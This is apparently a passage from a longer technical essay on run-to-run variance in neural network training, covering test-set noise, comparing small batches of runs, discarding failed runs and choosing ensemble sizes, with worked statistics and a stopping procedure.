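Even equally good networks get different scores on a finite test set, because each is right on some cases where another is wrong. To find out how much this matters, Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023). At the longest, 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

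Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different images are almost independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. With independent errors, the variance of the error rate across runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The small excess in variance estimates the real differences in quality between networks, which would remain on an unlimited supply of similar images. These differences have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. After 4 epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicts only 0.22, so the networks did differ in quality. With a small number of runs, both variances should use the divisor M − 1.

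For two-class problems, Jordan also derived the test-set noise from calibration. Suppose a share q of the networks assign an image to class 1. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of all such images really belong to class 1. A share 1 − q of the networks are wrong about those images, and a share q are wrong about the rest, so the average error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error on a single image is q(1 − q) in either case, exactly half as much. If real differences between networks are negligible, the variance of the error rate over n images is therefore

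error rate / 2n

If a classifier has a 10% error rate on 1,000 test images, that rate should vary by about 0.7 percentage points between runs, even if all the networks are equally good. The formula behind this estimate closely matched the results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.996).

For a similar network on the same photographs, Jordan's results cast doubt on Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. If test-set noise grows roughly with the square root of the error rate, the noise in Picard's longer runs, which had an error rate of 9.3%, would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. That is nearly all of the 0.20 points that Picard observed.

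Jordan found two exceptions. The first is unstable training, which produces real differences between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times, the standard deviation across runs was 2.24 points, and the estimated standard deviation of the real differences was 2.08. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The second exception is test data unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the real differences rose from 0.034 points on similar photographs to 0.257 on sketches. Engineers who use a network outside its training conditions may face the same problem.

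Searching for a good seed makes sense for BERT-large, but for Jordan's image classifiers it would mostly have selected networks that happened to suit the validation images. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should optimise the seed like any other setting. He also found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing, including comparing models while varying only the seed.

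For networks that predict a time series, whose errors are not independent, it is safer to divide the test set into two halves, keeping each simulation whole, and calculate the correlation r between the runs' errors on the two halves. If the halves are equally difficult, real differences account for a share

2r/(1 + r)

of the variance on the full test set. A correlation of 0.5 would mean two-thirds. The check needs more than a handful of runs, since with ten runs a true correlation of zero often appears as 0.3 or −0.3.

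### Repeated training of language models

Researchers have only recently begun to repeat language model training runs in any number, because each run takes so much computation. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that chance alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is enough to hide many differences between architectures.

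Training a model on artificial languages made of matching brackets before it sees real text looked promising in a single run. An earlier study reported that this reduced the amount of text needed by 33%. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the technique with three seeds per set-up. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of human language, artificial language and method of splitting text into units. The technique helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt with all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22.

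If the technique had no effect, about 6 combinations would show three gains by chance, 6 would show three losses and 36 would be mixed. The technique therefore seems to help more often than it hurts, although the combinations are not fully independent because some presumably share comparison runs. A single run is a poor guide to whether the technique helps in a particular case.

At a larger scale, the benefit was more consistent across seeds, at least on some measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in average test performance for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an error histogram describes a recipe only on the measure used to make it.

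Fine-tuning an existing model can be just as variable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to explain small differences in accuracy, and built five more training datasets to do so. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range wider than every effect they had been studying. The low-scoring network also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its score reflects a real change in behaviour. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail this way, but one failure in three runs is consistent with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

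Measuring the variation within one run takes less compute than training the network repeatedly. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained models with a billion parameters using ten different sets of starting weights and ten different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last saved versions of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The variation within one run can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks, but it cannot reveal a second peak in the histogram of error across runs, because all the saved versions come from the same run.

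### Comparing two batches of runs

A rank test suits small batches because it makes no assumption about the shape of the histogram, and one terrible run cannot dominate the result. The Mann–Whitney test compares every run in one batch with every run in the other and counts how often the run from the first batch is better. With five runs in each batch, there are 25 comparisons. If the recipes are equivalent, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ranks between the batches are equally likely. Two of them separate the batches completely, so complete separation has p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008.

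Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used this test on networks that replaced part of a simulation of a collapsing star. For each trained network, they counted the time steps before the simulation crashed. Repeating a simulation with the same network always gave the same number, so all the variation came from training. Networks trained only on the dense core lasted 70, 73, 75, 89 and 102 steps, all longer than the networks trained on the whole star, which lasted 13, 21, 21, 26 and 29.

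Two other differences disappeared over five seeds. Doubling the width of the whole-star network and giving more weight in training to the cells where crashes began had looked clearly harmful with one seed. Over five, both versions had a median of 22 steps, compared with 21 for the original (p = 0.84 and 0.52). The original's standard deviation was about 6 steps, so five runs per batch could reliably detect only a change of at least about 14 steps. The results therefore refute the apparent harm but do not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

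A histogram of ordinary test errors could not have adequately replaced these counts. Among 14 of the networks, larger errors on stored data went with longer survival, but only because the core-trained networks had both larger errors and longer survival. Within each type of network, error and survival were not significantly related.

Thümmler and Kuroda also retrained their most successful configuration, which had once lasted 2,625 steps. Five new networks lasted 666, 985, 1,086, 1,183 and 1,862 steps. The researchers attribute the original result to lucky starting weights, which is plausible, since one run in six will beat five others by chance. They also mention a run of the same configuration that passed 4,000 steps. If that run used a separately trained network, both early runs would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all five later ones. Either the researchers remembered their best runs,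 or something in the method changed without their noticing.

The table shows how little small batches can detect. The last column assumes bell-shaped histograms of equal width and a standard t-test at the 5% level:

| Runs in each batch | Smallest possible p in the rank test | Difference in means detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 5 | 0.008 | 2.3 standard deviations |
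| 10 | Below 0.0001 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 20 | Below 0.0001 | 1.1 standard deviations |

With three runs in each batch, the rank test cannot reach the 5% significance level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per batch to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These numbers are rough because they rely on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

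Differences in failure rates are even harder to detect. If one recipe fails in 20% of runs and another never fails, comparing ten runs of each will show a significant difference only about 3% of the time.

The rank test can also miss a difference in width between two histograms with the same centre, which a permutation test can detect. The researcher chooses a statistic in advance, such as the difference in interquartile range or the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, and recalculates it for every possible reassignment of the runs to the two batches. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Using the same seeds in both batches does not necessarily create matched pairs because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

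In the nuclear study, training with more seeds strengthened the conclusion that the newer recipe was better. Jeong and colleagues counted a 72-hour forecast as a failure if it was worse than predicting each variable's average. An archived network trained with their older recipe failed in 9.7% of 1,100 accident scenarios, and one trained with the newer recipe failed in 3.2%. Four new runs of the older recipe failed in 11.2% to 17.2%, so the archived network had been unusually good and the first comparison had understated the improvement. Four runs of the newer recipe failed in 2.7% to 4.8%. The two recipes' failure rates do not overlap (p = 0.029), but the recipes differ in several settings, so it is unclear which change helped.

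The four counts for the newer recipe have a standard deviation of 11.5. If the networks were equally good and their failures in different scenarios were independent, test-set noise would produce a standard deviation of at most about 6.4. Real differences between the networks therefore probably account for most of the variance, unlike in Jordan's image classifiers.

### Discarding failed runs

Some researchers remove poor runs before they build an ensemble. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2018), in *Deep Confidence*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict how strongly molecules act on proteins. They kept only the networks whose root-mean-square error on the validation data was below 1.2 units on a logarithmic scale, about twice the experimental uncertainty.

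A fixed threshold like this can let useless networks through. A network that predicts the average activity for every molecule has an error about equal to the standard deviation of the data, which can be below 1.2 if the molecules have similar activities. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender noticed this and removed such networks when they built ensembles from successive stages of a single run, but for separately trained networks they describe only the threshold. Comparing each network's error with that of a constant guess would catch these networks in both cases.

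Discarding failed runs can change the histogram greatly. Suppose 90% of runs have errors around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10% fail, with errors around 3.0. All the runs together have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Without the failures, these fall to 1.0 and 0.1, but the lower figures apply only to users who also check for failed runs and discard them.

The exact threshold for discarding runs hardly matters if it falls in a wide gap between two peaks. Cutting through a single peak is riskier. Removing the worse half of a bell-shaped histogram lowers the mean validation error by 0.8 standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation by 40%, but little of that improvement carries over to new data if the differences between runs were mostly noise. When Jordan selected the best 15% of the BERT-base runs by validation score, they were only 0.09 points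 better than average on the test set. The selected networks may also agree with each other more than the full set did, which would make the ensemble's spread smaller than the variation the training recipe produces.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports results from three seeds for most configurations. For one configuration it reports only two, and states that the third run diverged. Without that note, readers couldn't tell from the average of the two remaining runs that one of the three had failed.

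## How many training runs are enough

The number of training runs needed depends on which summary of the ensemble a user wants and how precisely. Three runs, one of which diverged, provide very little information about how often a training recipe fails, but they may be enough to improve a prediction by averaging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks, and the reactor study trained about 10,000 for each variable. Either number can be reasonable, depending on the user's purpose.

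More runs reduce only the error from having a finite sample of runs, not any bias that all the members share. For example, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* that large ensembles of narrow networks still performed worse than one wider network.

### The average and the spread

Suppose the predictions for one input have a standard deviation of σ across all the runs that a recipe could produce. If the runs are independent, the average of M of them has a standard error of

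σ/√M

With 25 runs, the average is typically off by a fifth of the spread, and with 100 runs by a tenth. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The spread is harder to estimate. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the standard deviation s calculated from M members (with the divisor M − 1) has a relative standard error of about

1/√(2(M − 1))

This is 35% for five members, 24% for ten and 7% for 100. As Tangsali and colleagues point out, the estimated variance is least stable in the small ensembles that are practical for large engineering networks. The table shows what this means for a user. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the measured one:

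| Members | Relative error of the spread | True spread divided by measured spread | Further members inside mean ± 2s | Multiple of s needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 | 77% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.9 | 86% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 | 91% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.76 to 1.5 | 93% | 2.14 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 | 95% | 2.03 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.16 | 95% | 1.99 |

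If five members have a spread of 1 degree, the recipe's true spread could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 2.9 degrees.

The last two columns concern the common band of the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. With a very large ensemble, this band would contain about 95% of further members. With five members it contains only 86% on average, because both the centre and the width of the band are estimates. The difference between a new member and the average of the old ones has variance σ²(1 + 1/M). Dividing that difference by s instead of the unknown σ produces a Student t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. The share inside the band is therefore

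P(|t| < 2/√(1 + 1/M))

For five members, the limit is 1.83 and the probability is 0.86. To get a 95% band, a user can multiply s by the number in the last column instead of by 2.

Dividing by M instead of M − 1 lowers the share further, to 82% for five members. The ten-member band in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* used the divisor M, so it should contain about 90% of further members. That shortfall is far too small to explain why the band contained the simulated displacement at only 42% of time steps. The percentages in the table measure how often a band contains another training run's prediction, and the true value can be much further from the ensemble's predictions than another run would be.

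### When the tails are heavy

The formula for the error of the spread assumes a bell curve. For other shapes, the relative error is approximately

½ √((κ − 3)/M + 2/(M − 1))

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For a bell curve, κ is 3 and the formula reduces to the simpler one. In a large ensemble, reaching a given precision takes about (κ − 1)/2 times as many runs as it would for a bell curve, or 2.5 times as many when κ is 6.

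Rare failures can make the kurtosis very large. Suppose 1% of runs fail and predict one value, while all the others predict another. The kurtosis is then 98, and the formula gives an error of 49% for 100 runs. The main problem, which this figure doesn't show, is that about 37% of such ensembles would contain no failed run and would therefore show no spread. Estimating the kurtosis from the same runs doesn't help, because they may not include the rare failures that raise it.

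### Extremes and whole distributions

An engineer who wants to know how hot a part might get needs an upper bound more than an average. A simple choice is the largest prediction in the ensemble. The chance that all M members fall below the 95th percentile of the recipe's predictions is 0.95ᴹ, which first drops below 5% at M = 59. With 59 runs, one can be 95% confident that the largest prediction exceeds at least 95% of those the recipe could produce.

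A two-sided version uses the interval from the smallest prediction to the largest. It contains at least 95% of possible predictions, with 95% confidence, when

0.95ᴹ + 0.05 M × 0.95ᴹ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires 93 runs. Neither number depends on the shape of the distribution. Engineers call this method Wilks' formula. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper in a nuclear engineering journal, discusses its practical use. OIML's metrology guide gives a more general condition for an interval between any two ranked results. For example, with 100,000 trials and 99% confidence, its 95% interval runs from the 2,420th result to the 97,581st.

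Small ensembles often miss extreme predictions. The largest of ten predictions exceeds the 95th percentile only 40% of the time, and the range of five predictions contains, on average, two-thirds of further predictions. The range keeps growing as runs are added, so it makes sense to say that it covers a certain share of runs, but not that it has converged.

Someone who wants the whole distribution can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The chance that the ensemble's cumulative distribution differs from the recipe's by more than ε at any point is at most

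2 exp(−2Mε²)

M must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740, for the error to stay within 0.05 everywhere with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1 requires 185 runs, and a limit of 0.01 requires about 18,400. With 10,000 networks, as in the reactor study, the limit for each prediction is 0.014.

Even 0.05 is a loose limit in the tails, since a value that the ensemble places at the 97th percentile could actually lie at the 92nd. For a user who cares only about high values, 59 runs and Wilks' formula are more useful than this inequality.

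### The metrology guide's stopping rule

All these calculations fix the number of runs in advance. OIML also describes an adaptive procedure, which keeps adding trials until the results are stable. The user runs the trials in batches and calculates the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the coverage interval separately for each batch. If a result takes the values y₁, …, y_h in h batches and ȳ is their average, its estimated standard error is

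√[Σ (yᵣ − ȳ)² / (h(h − 1))]

The user stops when twice this error is no larger than the tolerance δ for all four results, then recalculates the results from all the trials together. δ is half a unit in the last meaningful digit of the standard deviation, as in the guide's test for comparing two intervals.

Take a spread of 0.35. With one meaningful digit it rounds to 0.4, so δ is 0.05. With two digits δ is 0.005. For a bell curve, the formulas above and the standard one for percentiles give these numbers of runs:

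| Result | Standard error | Runs for one digit | Runs for two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | σ/√(2(M − 1)) | about 98 | about 9,800 |
| Mean | σ/√M | 196 | 19,600 |
| End of 95% interval | 2.67σ/√M | about 1,400 | about 140,000 |

Each additional digit of precision requires a hundred times as many runs. Estimating only the standard deviation takes about 98 runs, but the full rule requires about 1,400 because the ends of the interval depend on the few runs in the tails. The guide allows users who don't need an interval to test only the mean and standard deviation, which reduces the number of runs to 196.

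The guide's examples agree with the last row. One example adds four quantities with bell-shaped distributions, which gives the sum a spread of 2.0, and uses a stricter tolerance of 0.01. The formula predicts 1.14 million trials, and the adaptive procedure stopped once after 1.23 million and once after 1.02 million.

Getting one meaningful digit of the spread takes about nine runs if the spread is 0.1 but about 650 if it is 0.9, because the tolerance is 0.05 in both cases. A relative tolerance avoids this difference. The ensemble needs about 2/r² runs to keep twice the error of the spread within a fraction r of the spread. That is 50 runs for a tolerance of 20%, 200 for 10% and 800 for 5%.

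The guide's batches contain at least 10,000 trials each, which is practical for a formula that a computer evaluates in microseconds, but few people can train even one batch of that many networks. Smaller batches work for estimating the mean, but there should be more than two of them. The estimated error is less than half its true value 38% of the time with two batches, but only about 1% of the time with ten. With two batches, the procedure would therefore often stop too early by chance. A batch of ten networks is too small to estimate the ends of a 95% interval.

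For slow models, such as detailed engineering simulations, the guide suggests running a small number of trials, such as 50 or 100, and calculating the interval from their mean and standard deviation by assuming a bell curve. This advice suits neural networks much better than the guide's usual figure of a million trials. The standard error of the estimated spread is about 10% with 50 runs and 7% with 100. So few runs cannot show the tails, so the user relies on the assumed bell curve to estimate them. The guide warns that the result is less reliable than one from many trials. The bell curve assumption is the method's main weakness for networks that sometimes fail.

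### Resampling an ensemble that already exists

The bootstrap estimates the error of almost any summary without training more networks. *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap* (Lopes, 2019) develops a version for ensembles that classify by vote. Its main examples are random forests, which consist of many randomised decision trees. The method also applies to other classifiers that are independent given the data, such as networks trained separately with different seeds.

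Lopes estimates how much the error rate of an ensemble of t classifiers would vary if the whole ensemble were retrained on the same data. Retraining it many times would measure this directly but take far too long. Lopes instead draws t classifiers with replacement from the existing ensemble, calculates the error rate of the resampled ensemble, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these error rates, σ̂, is the estimate.

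Lopes considers the ensemble large enough when 3σ̂ is within the user's tolerance. Because the variation shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of classifiers, the user can calculate how many more to train. Suppose 20 networks give σ̂ = 0.4 percentage points and the tolerance is 0.6. Since 3σ̂ is 1.2, twice the tolerance, the ensemble needs about four times as many networks, or 80.

The same idea works for the spread of numerical predictions. With 30 networks, the program draws 30 with replacement, calculates the spread of their predictions, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. It should draw whole networks, keeping each network's predictions for all inputs together. The spread of a total or of a later calculation then includes the correlations between predictions for different inputs. Unlike the bell-curve formula, this calculation adapts to the shape of the distribution across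 the runs.

The bootstrap cannot reveal outcomes that no run has produced. If none of the 30 networks failed, no resampled ensemble will contain a failure. The bootstrap also estimates extremes poorly, because about 63% of resampled ensembles have the same maximum as the original. It works badly with very few members too. Five networks allow only 126 different resampled ensembles, and the typical resampled variance is 20% too low.

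For voting between two classes, Lopes offers a cheaper check in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*. Let θ be the share of all possible classifiers that would vote for class 1 on a given test case, and let f(½) be the density of test cases from one class at θ = ½, where the vote is evenly split. In a large ensemble, the standard deviation of the error rate for that class is at most about

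f(½) / (2√t)

If f(½) is 0.2, the error rate of an ensemble of 100 has a standard deviation of at most one percentage point. Intuitively, retraining the ensemble can change the label only of cases where the vote is nearly even. The user can estimate f(½) with a single calculation from the votes on held-out cases, instead of recomputing the error rate for every resampled ensemble.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

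A plot of a summary against the number of ensemble members flattens even when the summary is still inaccurate, because each point shares almost all its members with the one before. Many people nevertheless stop adding members when the curve looks flat. If σ is the standard deviation across members, adding one member to M others typically moves the average by about σ/M, while the error of the average is still about σ/√M. With 100 members, each new member moves the average by about 1% of σ, but the average is typically off by 10% of σ.

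A better test is to compare the first M members with a separate batch of M, because the two batches share no runs. Their averages should typically differ by about σ√(2/M), where σ is the spread across members. For batches of 100, this is 14% of the spread. A user who finds that difference too large needs a bigger ensemble.

### Why accuracy levels off before the spread is known

A flat curve of accuracy is even less informative about the spread. Suppose an infinitely large ensemble would be wrong by b at some input. The expected squared error of an average of M members is

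b² + σ²/M

If b is 2 and σ is 1, the typical error is 2.24 for one network, 2.05 for five, 2.02 for ten and 2 for an infinite ensemble. The error of ten networks is within about 1% of the infinite ensemble's, but the spread estimated from them still has a standard error of 24%.

As the number of runs M grows, the ensemble's accuracy converges faster than its spread. The part of the squared error that averaging can remove shrinks as 1/M, and it is often small from the start compared with the error that all runs share. The uncertainty in the estimated spread shrinks only as 1/√M. Accuracy is also averaged over many test cases, so chance differences between cases partly cancel, whereas a user usually needs the spread for one particular case.

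Ensembles that predict by voting show a similar difference. The expected error rate of an ensemble with t members approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, but the error rate of a particular trained ensemble fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√t. Lopes warns that a user who looks only at the expected error may conclude much too early that the ensemble has converged.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues, in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived the corresponding result for classifiers that output probabilities. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the networks give to the correct class. If that probability has mean μ and variance v across runs, the expected loss for one test case with n networks is

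−ln μ + v/(2μ²n) + smaller terms

The first term is the loss of an infinite ensemble. The second is the increase in expected loss caused by random variation in the average probability, which occurs because the logarithm is curved. For μ = 0.6 and v = 0.04, the infinite ensemble has a loss of 0.511, and using only ten networks adds less than 0.006 to the expected loss.

Lobacheva and colleagues then measured the loss of image classifiers and fitted the curve c + bnᵃ to it. Theory gives a = −1 for large ensembles, but the fitted exponents were slightly closer to zero. For one standard network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the fit after calibration was about

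0.80 + 0.31 n^(−0.74)

On this curve, five networks give 70% of the improvement from an infinite ensemble, ten give 82% and 50 give 94%. Calibration here means choosing a "temperature", a single number that makes the predicted probabilities more or less extreme. The curve fitted well only when the researchers applied the temperature to each network before averaging. When they applied it afterwards, the loss did not always follow a power law.

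Such a curve can forecast whether training more networks is worthwhile. Lobacheva and colleagues used only six trained networks to estimate the loss of ensembles of one to four networks, then fitted the curve and extrapolated to much larger ensembles. The errors were about 10 to 100 times smaller than the loss. On the curve above, going from 8 networks to 64 lowers the loss by only 0.05, so an error of a tenth of the loss would be larger than the predicted gain, while an error of a hundredth would be small enough to be useful. The forecast covers only the loss, not how well the ensemble estimates its spread.

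### Estimates that grow with the ensemble

Some measures of uncertainty are also systematically too low in small ensembles. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained ten networks and calculated the uncertainty for every possible group of five. On CIFAR-10 photographs, epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, averaged 0.0585 across the groups of five, 17% lower than the 0.0706 for all ten networks. Aleatoric uncertainty barely changed, from 0.0480 with five networks to 0.0482 with ten.

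Part of the gap arises because mutual information compares each member with the average of the same members, which lies closer to them than the average of all possible runs does. When the disagreement is small, mutual information behaves like a variance calculated by dividing by M, the number of members, and is too low by a factor of about (M − 1)/M. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) raises the two figures to 0.073 and 0.078, which removes more than half of the gap.

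Wimmer and colleagues describe the results as quite robust to ensemble size, and in a simpler problem they found fairly stable values for sizes from 2 to 50. A 17% shift hardly matters when checking whether uncertainty rises as an image is blurred, but it can mislead a comparison between a five-member ensemble and a ten-member one, because the larger ensemble will appear more uncertain even if both were trained the same way.

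### What studies have found or chosen

Published ensemble sizes are hard to compare because each refers to a different summary. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few explicit tests in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*. They found that 32 members were enough for their calibration measures to converge on all five datasets, which covered liquids, solids and a small biological molecule. The networks, like Kellner and Ceriotti's, predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Training such an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of forces took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as training a single network, depending on the architecture.

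The figure of 32 does not apply generally, for two reasons. First, calibration measures average over many test cases, so errors in the spread at individual inputs partly cancel. At each input, the spread of 32 independent, normally distributed predictions would still have an error of 13%. Second, the members of a shallow ensemble are not independent runs. The program trains them together and adjusts their spread to match their errors, so a small ensemble can learn a suitable spread, which separately trained networks cannot do.

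Fewer networks can be enough when only the ranking of cases matters. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* tested how well uncertainty identifies answers that a doctor should check. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) removed the most uncertain cases first and measured how quickly accuracy rose among the rest. On medical multiple-choice questions, an ensemble of four networks that estimated epistemic uncertainty performed about as well as one of ten. A second ensemble, trained on disagreements between experts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, kept improving up to ten members.

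A noisy spread can still rank cases correctly if the true spreads differ by much more than the noise. But extra networks could improve little in this test, since ranking by the variance of the predictions reduced the shortfall from a perfect ranking by only 4.8% compared with a single network's confidence. The finding that four networks do as well as ten may therefore not hold for tasks where the spread is more informative.

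Benjamin and Iaccarino (2024), in *A systematic dataset generation technique applied to data-driven automotive aerodynamics*, trained 90 networks to predict the drag of cars. They based this number on *Uncertainty quantification in autoencoders predictions*, by Saetta, Tognaccini and Iaccarino, which they credit with finding that 50 members were enough for the uncertainty bounds to converge. That earlier paper studied autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed description of their data, and considered the effects of architecture, training settings and the choice of training data. The figure of 50 therefore does not apply directly to ensembles whose members differ only in their seeds.

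Benjamin and Iaccarino also varied more than the seed. Their 90 networks differed in starting weights, batches, number of layers and amount of dropout. Their "100% confidence intervals" appear to show the full range of the predictions. If so, the name is misleading, because the range of 90 independent predictions contains on average 98% of further ones. Wilks' formula gives 94% confidence that the range contains at least 95% of further predictions, and 95% confidence would require 93 networks. If the predictions were normally distributed, increasing the number of networks from 50 to 90 would widen the range by about 10%, even with no change in the distribution.

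Other choices rest on less evidence. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* used five, seven or ten networks because the researchers noticed no improvement with more than ten. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks to outline tumours in brain scans because each run took about 29 hours. It calculates the variance by dividing by three instead of two, so its disagreement scores are a third too low on average. This constant factor does not affect the ranking of the points in a scan, but scores from only three networks are also very noisy.

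### Counting the runs that are really independent

The largest ensembles often contain far fewer independent training runs than members. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) produced a 7,424-member weather forecast for each day of summer 2023. They used 29 separately trained networks and started each one from 256 slightly different descriptions of the current weather. According to *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), training each network took 16 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 119,000 GPU-hours for all 29.

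The large number of forecasts is useful for studying rare weather, because small differences in the starting state can grow into very different forecasts. But making more forecasts with each network does not improve the estimate of how much the networks differ. If the differences between networks follow a bell curve, their standard deviation estimated from 29 networks has an error of about 13%.

The effect on the average can be larger than people expect. Suppose that differences between networks and differences in the starting weather each account for half the variance, and that they simply add. The variance of the average is then

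0.5/29 + 0.5/7,424 ≈ 0.0173

as a fraction of the total variance. An average of only 58 fully independent forecasts would be equally precise.

If someone trains 20 networks on each of five resampled datasets, the 100 networks give a good estimate of the variation between seeds, but they reflect only five draws of the data. Training one network on each of 100 datasets would give a much better estimate of the total variation, although it could not separate the variation between seeds from the variation between datasets. A bootstrap should resample datasets in the first design, keeping each dataset's 20 networks together, and individual networks in the second.

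### A stopping procedure

An ensemble can measure the spread of its members' predictions within tolerance at a typical input and still get it very wrong at a few others. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the spread measured from five members is less than 15% of its true value at about one input in a thousand. With 100 members, it is less than 79% of its true value equally often. Someone who uses the spread to decide which predictions to trust is likely to pick the worst cases, because an underestimated spread makes a prediction look safe.

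The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Choose the summary and the tolerance before training. Someone who wants the spread of a predicted peak temperature to within 20% should expect to need about 50 runs. A one-sided bound with 95% coverage and 95% confidence needs 59. If the budget allows only ten, it is better to choose a less demanding summary now than to report a precise-looking spread later.

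2. Decide what should vary between runs and vary it independently each time. Fix the rule for failed runs at the same stage.

3. Train a first batch of about 20 networks, then add further batches of 10 or 20. Use the 1/√M rule to estimate how many more are necessary. If the first 20 give the spread with an error of 16% and the goal is 10%, the total should be about 50.

4. After each batch, resample whole networks and recalculate the summary that matters, including any later calculation. Stop when twice its standard error has been within the tolerance for two batches in a row. The second batch protects against stopping because of one lucky estimate.

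5. Check the worst inputs with fresh runs. Use the earlier batches to find the inputs with the largest and smallest spreads, then measure the spread at those inputs using only the later batches. Using the same runs for both steps would exaggerate the extremes, since an input can top the list partly by chance. If the fresh values differ by more than the tolerance, continue training or report a larger error for those inputs. The number of runs in the later batches determines how sensitive this check is.

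6. Report the number of runs, the number that failed, the divisor and the remaining error of each summary.

In the example with a spread of 0.35 and a tolerance of 0.05, a report might state that 2 of 122 runs diverged and that the other 120 had a spread of 0.35, with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error of their average would be 0.03.
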